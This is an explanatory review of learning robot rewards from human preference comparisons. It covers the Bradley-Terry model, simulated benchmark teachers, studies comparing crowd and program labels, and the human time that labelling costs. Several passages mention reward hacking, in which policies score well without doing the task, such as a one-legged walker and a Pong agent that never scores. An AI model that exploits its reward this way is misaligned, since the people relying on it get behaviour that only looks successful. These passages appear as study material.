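# Reinforcement learning from human feedback on physical robots: barriers to deployment and the transfer of benchmark gains

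## How does a robot learn from human preferences, and what do the benchmarks measure?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot using people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. It is the form that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes in robotics. Chatbot developers use the same idea, but their annotators compare written answers instead of movements.

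Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the robot is doing at every time step. The policy is the program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. One run of the policy on a task is a rollout, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per rollout.

Writing the reward is the hard part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from which most current methods descend, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not at all clear what formula would describe a properly scrambled egg. Engineers sometimes get round this by adding sensors. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions accelerometers for detecting that a door has opened and thermal cameras for detecting that liquid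 has poured. Even then the formula may be slightly wrong, and the robot may learn a behaviour that scores well without doing the job, which is known as reward exploitation or reward hacking. People who can't write the formula can usually still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

### The training loop

In its standard form the method repeats four steps.

1. The current policy runs and produces rollouts. Early on it is close to random, so the robot mostly twitches or falls over.
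2. The software cuts short segments out of the rollouts and shows them to an annotator two at a time, as video clips. The annotator picks the better one, declares a tie, or says that the two do not compare, in which case the software drops the pair. Each recorded judgement is a label.
3. A neural network, the reward model, trains on all the labels so far. Its input is what the robot sensed and did at one time step, and its output is a number for how good that step was.
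4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's output where a hand-written reward would normally go.

The improved policy then produces behaviour that nobody has judged, the annotator labels some of it, and the reward model trains again. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The reward model makes the method practical because the annotator judges only a sample and the model scores the rest. Christiano and colleagues collected judgements on less than 1% of the interactions between policy and environment.

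To choose which pairs to show the annotator, they trained several reward models on different random draws of the labels and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In their own tests, this crude measure of uncertainty did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

### From a choice to a number

A label says only "A is better than B", whereas the policy needs a reward at every step. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Write R(A) for the reward model's outputs summed over all the steps of segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The model then sets the probability that an annotator prefers A at

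P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp R(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), the logistic function of R(A) − R(B). The probability is one half when the two sums are equal and approaches 1 as R(A) − R(B) grows.

The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator declared a tie, the loss is the average of the negative logarithms for the two options.

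Suppose the summed rewards are 3 for segment A and 2 for segment B. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the annotator does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss in both cases, but the adjustment is stronger when the annotator prefers B, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in rewards then has size 0.73 rather than 0.27. After thousands of these updates, the reward model ranks most segments as the annotators did.

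The formula depends only on the difference between the two reward sums, so sums of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73, and the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the output to a fixed mean and spread before passing it to the policy optimiser. The formula alone also gives an annotator's mistake almost no probability when the difference is large. People make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer, so the 2017 system assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random. This keeps the predicted probability below 0.95, so no single wrong label can add more than about 3 to the model's loss.

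A label constrains only the total reward over a segment, not how it is divided among the steps. A total of 3 over five steps could mean 0.6 at each step, or 3 at one step and nothing at the other four, and both fit the label equally well. But the policy optimiser uses the predicted reward for each step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch is a core limitation of existing methods, and they update the policy on whole segments to avoid it. This beat the established step-by-step methods in their simulated tasks.

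### Online and offline training

The loop above is online training, in which the policy keeps producing new rollouts and annotators keep labelling them. In offline training, annotators label pairs from a fixed set of recorded rollouts, the reward model trains on the labels, and the policy then trains on the same recordings without running at all. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in between, which suits real machines. The researchers optimise the policy on a batch of data, run it to collect another batch, gather new labels and repeat.

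Offline training is attractive for robotics because a half-trained policy never moves a heavy arm, but it also means that nobody sees how the policy behaves until training ends. Christiano and colleagues tested a related setup, in which the policy kept practising but labels were collected only at the start of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early labels contained nothing to correct this behaviour because it did not exist when the annotators gave them. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the policy learns.

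### Two landmarks, 2017 and 2021

The 2017 work covered eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and seven Atari games, but used no physical robots. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read a one- or two-sentence task description, then compared clips of one to two seconds, spending three to five seconds on each comparison. With 700 human labels per robot task, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the benchmark reward, the hand-written reward that comes with a simulated task. The Atari games used 5,500 labels each, and the results were more mixed.

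Christiano and colleagues also ran the robot tasks with labels that a program generated from the benchmark reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as the program's labels and equally efficient. They did clearly better on one task, a four-legged "Ant", apparently because the instructions told people to favour an upright robot. The human results deserve some caution because each comes from a single training run, whereas the program-labelled curves average five, and because an author labelled two of the eight tasks for lack of time.

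In the best-known result, researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no benchmark reward, using 900 labels they supplied themselves in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes this as 900 bits of feedback, since a choice between two clips gives about one bit.

Four years later, PEBBLE changed the loop in two places to get more from each label. First, before asking for any labels, it rewards the policy for reaching situations unlike those it has already been in, so that the first clips show varied movement instead of random twitching. Second, it switches to an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from old rollouts as well as new ones. Old rollouts carry scores from an outdated reward model, so PEBBLE rescores all the stored rollouts every time the reward model changes.

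Lee and colleagues tested this mostly with a program in place of a human annotator. They allowed 400 to 1,400 labels on walking and running tasks, and 2,500 to 50,000 on tasks with a robot arm. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained directly on the benchmark reward. Their reimplementation of the 2017 method, even with 2,100 labels, did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on that reward. Part of PEBBLE's advantage comes from its more sample-efficient learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate how well each method uses its labels.

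In the small human part of the study, the authors acted as annotators and taught a few behaviours that no benchmark reward describes, such as a four-legged robot waving a chosen front leg (200 labels) and a backflip (50 labels). The backflip appears to need far fewer labels than the 900 used in 2017, but in both papers the evidence that it worked is video, not a score.

They observed that a simulated two-legged walker, trained on the benchmark's own reward, reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human labels, they got it to walk on both.

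### What the benchmark suites contain

Most of the published progress since 2017 comes from a few collections of simulated tasks.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark in which simple bodies must balance, reach, swim, walk or run. Almost every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per time step, and a scored episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. The reward for the running "Cheetah" is its forward speed in metres per second divided by 10, with a floor of 0 and a cap of 1, so a Cheetah that holds 5 metres per second scores 500. The formula does not measure joint strain, energy use or whether the gait would look sensible to an onlooker. The Walker's reward covers only an upright torso, a minimum height and forward speed, and a body hopping on one leg can satisfy all three. The suite is still in regular use, but some of its tasks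 have become too easy to tell methods apart. *V-Simba* (2026) leaves out the easy tasks for that reason and reports results on the medium and hard ones.

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to what people want robots to do. It has 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and placing an object at a target. The reward runs from 0 to 10 and adds up separate parts for reaching, grasping and placing. The designers chose this form so that existing algorithms could solve each task individually. Researchers usually report results as a success rate. The policy receives 39 numbers, including the exact positions of the gripper and the objects, rather than camera images. On a physical robot, those numbers would have to come from another source.

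*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that a new set of rewards had overwritten Meta-World's original set without documentation, and that papers had continued to compare results across the two. One multi-task method, PaCo, succeeded 26.2% of the time on a set of ten tasks under the old rewards and 73.6% under the new ones. The paper studied learning many tasks at once, not learning from preferences, but a gap that large could outweigh most claimed improvements.

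The usual benchmark for offline training is *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically a million time steps, with a simulator that scores the finished policy. One common kind of dataset comes from a simulated robot that Fu and colleagues stopped training partway, so it moves passably but not well. They regard real-world evaluation as the ideal but chose simulation because real systems are hard to standardise and share. *D5RL* (2024), a proposed successor, warns that scores on the most widely used offline datasets are approaching their ceiling and that those datasets may not reflect realistic tasks.

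### The simulated teacher

None of these suites includes human annotators, so for preference-based learning researchers usually use a simulated teacher, a program that adds up the benchmark reward over each of two segments and labels the one with the larger sum as better. For example, if the Cheetah runs at a steady 4.0 metres per second in one 50-step segment and 4.1 in another, the sums are 20.0 and 20.5. The program instantly labels the faster segment as better every time, although a person watching the two clips would struggle to see any difference.

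Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this practice into a benchmark, *B-Pref*, with two walking tasks from the Control Suite and two arm tasks from Meta-World. They call real human input ideal but did without it for two reasons. Testing many candidate algorithms with people would be too slow, and nobody can observe a person's internal reward, so there is nothing exact to score the trained policy against. A simulated teacher avoids the delay, and the reward that produces its labels can also be used to score the policy. Since a teacher that never errs is unrealistic, B-Pref also includes simulated teachers that make predefined kinds of mistakes.

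This convenience makes the evaluation circular. The same formula is used to generate the labels and score the results, so the benchmark measures how well an algorithm can recover a known function from comparisons. That is worth knowing, and an algorithm that fails at it is unlikely to do better with people. But the field is motivated by tasks for which no such formula exists. The test also can't reveal that a formula is poor, so the one-legged walk would count as a complete success under a simulated teacher.

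It remains standard for a program to supply the preference labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) train on D4RL and Meta-World data, starting from just ten labelled pairs. A program supplies those labels, which they describe as "following common practice". They also include some real tabletop tasks. Taranovic and colleagues likewise take their labels from a program with access to the true reward or a similar expert measure.

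### What a reported gain is

When a paper in this field reports an improvement, the new method has nearly always earned more benchmark reward, or a higher success rate on Meta-World, than an older method given the same number of labels. Sometimes the improvement is instead the same score from fewer labels. B-Pref divides the average return of the preference-trained policy by that of a policy trained on the benchmark reward itself. If ordinary reinforcement learning scores 950 on a walking task and the preference-based method scores 760, the normalised return is 0.80. The study used 500 to 2,000 labels for walking and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm.

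That fraction measures nothing about people or physical robots. A gain is useful on a physical robot only if it survives several changes together. The labels have to come from people, who tire, overlook things, and may disagree about what good behaviour is. The reward model has to be accurate for whatever the policy ends up doing, including behaviour no annotator has seen, and there is no benchmark reward to check it against. The policy also has to work under real physics, with friction, delay and worn parts that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. Lee and colleagues list as a limitation of the B-Pref study that they did not examine in depth whether a learned reward still works when the dynamics change, which would be a milder test than real physics.

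## Do results obtained with simulated teachers hold with real people?

Few studies have checked whether results from simulated teachers hold with real people. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Of the studies with human participants, only 41% included non-experts. In the two comparisons that ran several methods with both simulated and human labels, the method that led with simulated labels also led with human ones. But the scores changed, in one case sharply, and human labels sometimes led to a different behaviour from the one the benchmark rewards.

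### The errors that B-Pref simulates

Lee and colleagues built five departures from perfect labelling into B-Pref. A single program produces all five, working through four steps for each pair of segments.

1. **Skipped queries.** If both reward sums are below a threshold δ_skip, the program discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth choosing.
2. **Ties.** If the two sums differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, it records a tie.
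3. **Random choice and short-sightedness.** Otherwise it picks segment A with probability

   P(A over B) = exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_t(A)) / [exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_t(A)) + exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_t(B))],

   where r_t is the benchmark reward at step t and H is the number of steps in a segment.
4. **Mistakes.** It then flips the choice with probability ε.

The constant β sets how reliably the simulated teacher picks the better segment. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β goes to infinity it always picks the segment with the larger sum. At β = 1 and γ = 1 it follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. With β = 1, it picks the faster of the two Cheetah segments, whose sums are 20.0 and 20.5, only 62% of the time.

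When the constant γ is below 1, the program is short-sighted because it gives more weight to later steps. With γ = 0.9 and a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight.

B-Pref tests these departures one at a time, with β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 or a positive threshold. Wrong labels, whether from β = 1 or from the 10% mistake rate, often led to poor performance for both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Ties and skipped pairs were much less harmful, and on the four-legged walking task they gave better results than perfect labels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single departure matches how people behave, and suggest combining them.

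In every version, though, the benchmark reward still defines the right answer, which the teacher reports imperfectly, and real people may consider a different answer right.

### What a crowd did with the same clips

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained the Control Suite's two-legged Walker to stand, walk and run, using labels from either a perfect simulated teacher or a crowd. In the crowd version, fifty people labelled each pair and the majority vote became the label. A total of 2,033 people from 46 countries took part. Both versions used the same PEBBLE-style algorithm, with 1,000 labels spread over ten rounds.

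In the first round, all three tasks used the same clips and differed only in their instructions. The crowd's label matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some of the mismatches must be ties, which people often declared and the program never did. A fixed mistake rate like the one B-Pref simulates can't explain this pattern, because it would produce the same match rate on all three tasks. Individual carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because independent slips mostly cancel out in a vote of fifty. B-Pref's ties and skipped queries look more realistic, since the researchers also dropped 27 of the 200 pairs because the crowd could not judge them.

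Despite the mismatches, human labels produced better policies after one round of labels and 20,000 training steps. Policies trained on the crowd's labels earned 0.66 (stand), 0.87 (walk) and 1.01 (run) of the return of a policy trained on the benchmark reward, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for policies trained on the program's labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the difference to the ties. When both clips show a robot flailing, a forced choice trains the reward model on a nearly meaningless distinction, which would also explain why ties helped in B-Pref.

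The crowd-trained and program-trained policies performed almost identically until the last round of labels, at step 190,000. Over the rest of training, the crowd-trained policies did worse, averaging 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53, against 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for the program-trained ones. Metcalf and colleagues think that people, unlike the program, struggle to choose between two good attempts.

That is plausible for walking and running, where ties became more common again late in training. It fits standing less well, although standing has by far the largest gap. By the eighth round, the annotators agreed with one another on most standing pairs and were declaring fewer ties, yet they matched the program less on standing than on the other tasks. They may have shared an idea of good standing that differs from what the formula rewards. Since the study scored every policy on the benchmark reward, a policy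 that satisfied the annotators but scored poorly on the formula would count as a failure.

### Human labels on recorded data

Most other evidence comes from offline training, where researchers can collect a small set of human labels once and reuse it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) released the label sets that later papers use most with *Preference Transformer*. These sets contain 100 or 500 labelled pairs of 100-step segments per task. The annotators were experts who followed written criteria similar to the benchmark reward, such as moving forward without falling, so their labels are an easier test than labels from the general public.

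Kim and colleagues doubted that people judge a clip by adding up equally weighted steps. Viewers react strongly to striking moments, and an early stumble can affect how they judge what follows. The researchers therefore replaced the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum, Σ w_t r_t. The reward r_t can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w_t can depend on the whole clip. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher also weights steps unequally, but it always favours the end of the clip, whereas this model learns from the labels which steps matter.

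With the same human labels, policies using this reward model averaged 83.7 on walking and hopping tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Policies using the standard reward model averaged 62.4, and those using the true benchmark reward averaged 84.4. The gain was small on robot-arm tasks, where the success rate was 74.7%, compared with 72.8% for the standard model. The new model also uses a more powerful type of network, so the gain doesn't prove that people weight moments unequally.

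The largest improvement, from 20.2 to 49.4, was on a maze task called AntMaze, but it is hard to interpret. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) later found that the maze's recordings are based on a randomly placed goal, while the test environment always puts the goal in the same place. When they corrected this mismatch, none of the methods they tried scored above 15, even with the true reward.

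An and colleagues' own method, DPPO, has no reward model. It first trains a network to predict which of two segments the annotator would prefer, and uses the predictions to label many more pairs. It then trains the policy to act more like the preferred segment than the rejected one. Write d(A) for the average distance between the actions recorded in segment A and the actions the policy would take in the same situations. If A is the preferred segment, the policy maximises

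log [exp(−d(A)) / (exp(−d(A)) + exp(−λ d(B)))],

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the policy could drift equally far from both segments at no cost. A smaller λ penalises that.

An and colleagues compared DPPO with two methods that pair Preference Transformer's reward model with a standard offline algorithm, either IQL or CQL. With human labels on the walking and hopping tasks, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2. With a simulated teacher, DPPO and the IQL version scored about the same as before, but the CQL version did much worse. The order of the three methods held, but a researcher with only the simulated results would have badly underestimated the CQL version. An and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they conclude that human and simulated labels have different characteristics and are not interchangeable.

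### Labels that contradict the reward more often than a coin toss

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked two of the Preference Transformer label sets against the benchmark reward. Both sets cover recordings of a simulated 24-joint hand manipulating a pen, from the Adroit group of tasks. One set uses human demonstrations (pen-human), and the other uses recordings derived from a policy that imitates them (pen-cloned). The human labels contradicted the benchmark reward 60% of the time in pen-human and 55% in pen-cloned, compared with the 50% expected from random labels.

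Each set has only 100 labelled pairs, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points and a result of 55% could easily be chance. A hundred fair coin tosses would land at least as far from 50% as the pen-human set's 60% about 6% of the time. Together, the two sets are weak evidence that the labels tend to contradict the reward rather than being unrelated to it. Even that evidence could disappear depending on how ties were counted, which Yang and colleagues don't report. If 20 of the 100 pen-human labels were ties counted as contradictions, the other 80 would split evenly.

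Careless labelling alone cannot push the contradiction rate above 50%, except by luck. If a share c of the labels are coin tosses and the rest follow the reward, the rate is c/2. A rate that is really above 50% requires annotators who consistently prefer something that the reward scores lower. They may have misunderstood the task, or they may value something else, such as a secure grip. Or the labels may be right and the reward a poor description of good pen handling. The percentage does not show which explanation is correct. The same problem appeared in a drone study, where the annotator and the hand-written reward agreed on only 60.7% of pairs.

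Yang and colleagues attribute the figures to noisy labels. They added artificial errors to the labels for a four-legged robot, saw every preference-based method they tested get worse as the error rate approached 50%, and concluded that poor labels are the main limit on their method's performance on Adroit. Yet the same method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two pen tasks. DPPO, trained on the same labels, averaged 75.7 in An and colleagues' tests, while IQL and CQL averaged 52.6 and 43.3 with the true reward. Such good scores from methods trained on these labels would be surprising if the labels were pure noise.

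They don't show that the labels are good, however. If every label were random, the preferred and rejected segments would on average be equally far from the policy, at distance d. DPPO's objective would then be roughly −log(1 + exp((1 − λ)d)), which increases as d shrinks, so training would still move the policy towards the recorded actions. Here those actions come from human demonstrations or imitations of them. Yang and colleagues also added an imitation component to their method for the pen tasks. Both methods could therefore do well by copying competent behaviour and learning little from the labels. The four-legged robot's recordings came from undirected exploration, so its policy had to learn the goal from the labels.

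The noise interpretation is therefore possible but unproven. Two inexpensive experiments would help settle it. Retraining on shuffled labels would show whether the labels affect the scores. Having new annotators label the same 200 pairs would show whether the original choices were careless, since careless choices wouldn't repeat.

### Do people judge the reward sum or the regret?

Careful people might also systematically disagree with a reward sum because the clips they compare start from different situations. Suppose a robot arm earns more reward the closer it is to a button. In clip A, it starts far away and moves straight towards the button, collecting a total of 5. In clip B, it starts beside the button and slowly drifts off, collecting 20. Many people would pick A, but the perfect B-Pref teacher picks B because, like every B-Pref teacher, it computes its choice from the rewards inside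 the clips.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people judge regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour from its starting point. Write V*(s) for the total reward that a perfect policy would still collect from situation s. If the physics has no randomness,

regret(A) = V*(start of A) − [R(A) + V*(end of A)],

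and the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))). Suppose that V* is 60 at the start of clip A and 55 at its end. The regret is 60 − (5 + 55) = 0, so the arm did everything right. If V* falls from 100 to 70 over clip B, the regret is 100 − (20 + 70) = 10. The model predicts a near-certain preference for A.

Besides intuition, Knox and colleagues offered three arguments for the regret model. In theory, labels based on regret contain information about the reward that labels based on sums can lack. The regret model also gave a higher likelihood to a set of real human preferences than the sum-based model did. Learning with it took fewer labels, both human and simulated.

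V* assumes perfect behaviour after the clip ends, but a viewer has to guess what the robot can do. If a clip ends with the arm carrying a glass along the edge of a table, a viewer may see a good short cut or expect an accident, depending on whether they trust the robot. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected people's preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In its simulated experiments, it was often a mistake for annotators to assume that the agent would behave optimally. These results support the idea that people look beyond the rewards inside the clip, but not that they judge every clip against optimal behaviour.

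The dispute may matter less for training than for evaluation. Regret is a sum over steps, so an ordinary reward model can fit labels based on it. The model learns the original reward plus the change in V* at each step. Over a complete rollout, those changes add up to a quantity fixed by the starting point, so in theory the best policy stays the same. This isn't guaranteed with a few hundred labels and an imperfect network, and B-Pref can't be used to measure how large the problem is, because none of its simulated teachers judges by regret.

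### Do rankings of algorithms survive?

A large lead probably survives the switch to human labels. The evidence for small leads is much weaker.

Muslimani and Taylor ran the only test here in which people from outside the research team labelled for two competing algorithms. Their technique, SDP, records a robot moving at random, gives every recorded step the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on this data before asking for any labels. Annotators then don't have to use their first labels to teach the model that random movement is bad. In tests with a simulated teacher, adding SDP to four algorithms on nine tasks significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly harmed it.

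The researchers then recruited 16 people to provide labels for PEBBLE with and without SDP. Seven worked on swinging up a pendulum, with a budget of 40 labels, and 12 worked on swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, with a budget of 48. On both tasks, SDP significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning, and on the cart task it did about as well with people as with the simulated teacher. The result is encouraging but comes from an easy case. The researchers chose tasks that need few labels, anyone can see whether a pole is upright, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning.

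Metcalf and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so their study can't show whether methods rank differently when people replace simulated teachers. But human and simulated labels diverged late in training, when the behaviour was already good, and papers usually rank methods by their final scores. A method that wins by exploiting tiny differences between two good attempts could therefore lose its advantage with people.

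Rankings are less stable than they appear in published tables, even when the labels come from the same source. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, reran DPPO and Preference Transformer (with IQL) on the same human labels that An and colleagues used. The table gives the average scores from both papers for a one-legged hopping robot and an arm in a simulated kitchen.

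| Recordings | Preference Transformer, An and colleagues | DPPO, An and colleagues | Preference Transformer, Rajaram and colleagues | DPPO, Rajaram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 59.7 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 67.8 | 107.2 | 89.6 | 108.1 |
| Kitchen, partial | 40.2 | 49.4 | 59.5 | 40.4 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 48.0 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 43.6 |

DPPO wins all four comparisons in the paper that introduced it, but in the rerun it wins only the second row, where its lead is large in both papers. The two teams used different numbers of training runs and different rules for reporting scores, and many of the averages have standard deviations above 15 points.

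Rajaram and colleagues also flipped some of the human labels at random, much as B-Pref's mistake-prone teacher does. With 10% of labels flipped, DPPO still led the four methods they compared on that same row, scoring 100.3. At 20% it came last with 28.9, but at 40% it scored 55.1. More wrong labels should not improve the score, so part of that swing is probably chance. A lead of a few points under a simulated teacher is therefore a poor reason to choose a method for use with people.

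## How much human time does the feedback take?

Judging two short clips takes a few seconds, so several hundred labels take a person about an hour. The largest label budgets in the arm benchmarks would take weeks of full-time work. On a physical robot, someone must also supervise the rollouts and put the objects back after each one. Researchers have developed many ways to train a policy with fewer labels, but have tested them mostly with simulated teachers. These methods also do little to reduce the time the robot needs.

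### The parts of the cost

The human time that goes into one policy is roughly

T = N(w + d) + U + M(s + r).

N is the number of pairs the annotator sees, w is the time spent watching each pair, and d is the time spent deciding. U is the time the annotator spends waiting while the policy trains. M is the number of rollouts on a physical robot, each of which takes time s to supervise and time r to reset. In simulation the last term is zero, because the software resets the scene and nobody has to supervise.

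For clips of one to two seconds, w + d is small. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each experiment. Harder questions take longer. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) reports an average of 27 seconds per query in a study of 25 people designing signals for a robot. Some studies also make the decision easier than it would be in practice. In the human test of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), volunteers saw each clip's total benchmark reward to help them judge close pairs, which isn't possible in a task without a reward formula.

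An annotator can spend more time waiting than judging clips. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone on one person's labels. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips, rejected 64 as too hard to judge and labelled the other 1,000. Labelling and training together took 4 hours 43 minutes, so judging took at most 16 seconds per pair on average. If each pair took three to five seconds, judging would account for 53 to 89 of the 283 minutes and waiting for most of the rest. *RIME* (2024) reports a similar split for a simulated hopping robot, with about 5 minutes of labelling in a 20-minute session.

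This limits what label-saving methods can achieve. Even if each pair took five seconds to label, a method that needed a tenth as many labels would have saved only 80 of the drone annotator's 283 minutes, unless training also became shorter. The annotator couldn't easily do other work between batches either, because the software presented about ten pairs to label every three or four minutes.

One remedy is to train several policies at once. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) had one person label for four policies in parallel on a single computer. With 36 to 100 pairs per policy, the sessions lasted 22 to 60 minutes, or 9 to 11 seconds per pair, including waiting time.

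Changing what people are asked can reduce the time they spend watching the robot. Torne and colleagues collected each label about 1.85 times faster by asking about several aspects of a pair of behaviours, such as speed and care, after a single viewing. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that learning from corrections in ordinary language was almost twice as fast in wall-clock time as learning from comparisons, because the user watches one behaviour instead of two.

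On a physical robot, supervising and resetting rollouts, the term M(s + r), can take as much human time as labelling. To teach an arm to set a table, Torne and colleagues used 270 robot rollouts and 325 compared pairs. Each minute of supervision and resetting per rollout would add 4.5 hours to the total, however many pairs were compared, and each minute of watching and deciding per pair would add 5.4 hours.

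Simulation makes the robot's running time easy to overlook. Merk and colleagues trained for 30 million control steps, which would take 167 hours of flight on their physical drone at 50 commands per second. Fifty simulated drones flying in parallel finished in an afternoon.

### Label budgets and demonstrations

The table converts label budgets into hours at 4 seconds per label (the middle of the contractors' range) and at 16 seconds (the upper limit from the drone study).

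| Labels | Example | At 4 seconds | At 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Largest human budget per policy in Hejna and Sadigh | 7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 500 | Human labels per arm task in Taranovic and colleagues | 33 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1,400 | Largest walking budget for PEBBLE in Lee and colleagues | 1.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 20,000 | Larger arm budget in B-Pref | 22 hours | 89 hours |
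| 50,000 | Largest arm budget for PEBBLE in Lee and colleagues | 56 hours | 222 hours |

Experiments with people use label counts near the top of this table. *CLARIFY* (2025) used 20 or 100 labels per training run, all from its own authors. Taranovic and colleagues reached 500 per task by asking ten outsiders for 50 comparisons each. Spreading the work across people shortens the wait for labels but does not reduce the total hours. Results at 20,000 labels therefore rely on an amount of feedback that almost nobody has tried to collect from people.

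The usual alternative is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task and the policy learns to imitate the recordings. Bıyık says the standard practice is to collect hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task. If each takes a minute to perform and half a minute to reset, 200 demonstrations take 5 hours, the same as 4,500 labels at 4 seconds each or about 1,100 at 16 seconds.

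Preferences therefore do not clearly take less human time to collect than demonstrations. Their advantage is that the annotator needs no skill in steering a robot. Bıyık warns that each answer carries so little information that learning from preferences can require many more rounds of interaction, which is impractical for ordinary users. Researchers also often collect preferences in addition to demonstrations. Torne and colleagues, for example, started with 100 to 148 demonstrations in three of their four physical tasks and then collected preferences as well.

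### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The oldest way to reduce the number of labels needed is to choose more carefully which pairs of clips people compare. If the reward model can already predict which clip a person will prefer, the label adds almost no information. PEBBLE therefore includes an option called entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50.

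The weakness of this rule is that a prediction can be close to 50–50 for two different reasons. Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely to be right. For one pair of clips, the first candidate gives clip A a 95% chance of winning and the second gives it 5%. For another pair, both give it 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only the answer about the first pair helps to show which candidate is right.

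Bıyık's information-gain method makes this distinction. It picks the pair with the largest value of

H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward),

where H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a coin toss, and the average runs over the candidate rewards. The first pair scores 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits and the second scores 1 − 1 = 0. Choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagree, as in the 2017 work, is a cheaper approximation of the same idea.

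Bıyık reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency over the question-selection methods of the time, measured in answers rather than robot time, but does not say whether people or a program gave the answers. The method must solve an optimisation problem before each question, which adds to the waiting time. To shorten the wait, his group later developed ways to pick a varied batch of questions at once.

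Hejna and Sadigh found that pairs of clips chosen because the reward models disagree about them often look identical to a human. The models may disagree strongly over a difference in joint angles too slight for a viewer to notice. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip pairs and chose half of the questions on the arm tasks at random. In their tests with a simulated teacher, which can always tell two clips apart, choosing by disagreement helped on some tasks and made no difference on others.

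### Why a better reward model may not give a better policy

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation for why carefully chosen questions often do little better than random ones. Methods like PEBBLE pick pairs from all the stored rollouts, including those of much earlier policies. Suppose an arm has learned to reach a block and is now learning to grasp it. A pair of old clips of the arm waving about far from the block may cause the most disagreement, so the software has a person compare them. The label makes the reward model more accurate overall, but the policy no longer visits those situations. Its next update depends on the predicted rewards for different ways of grasping, which are no more accurate than before.

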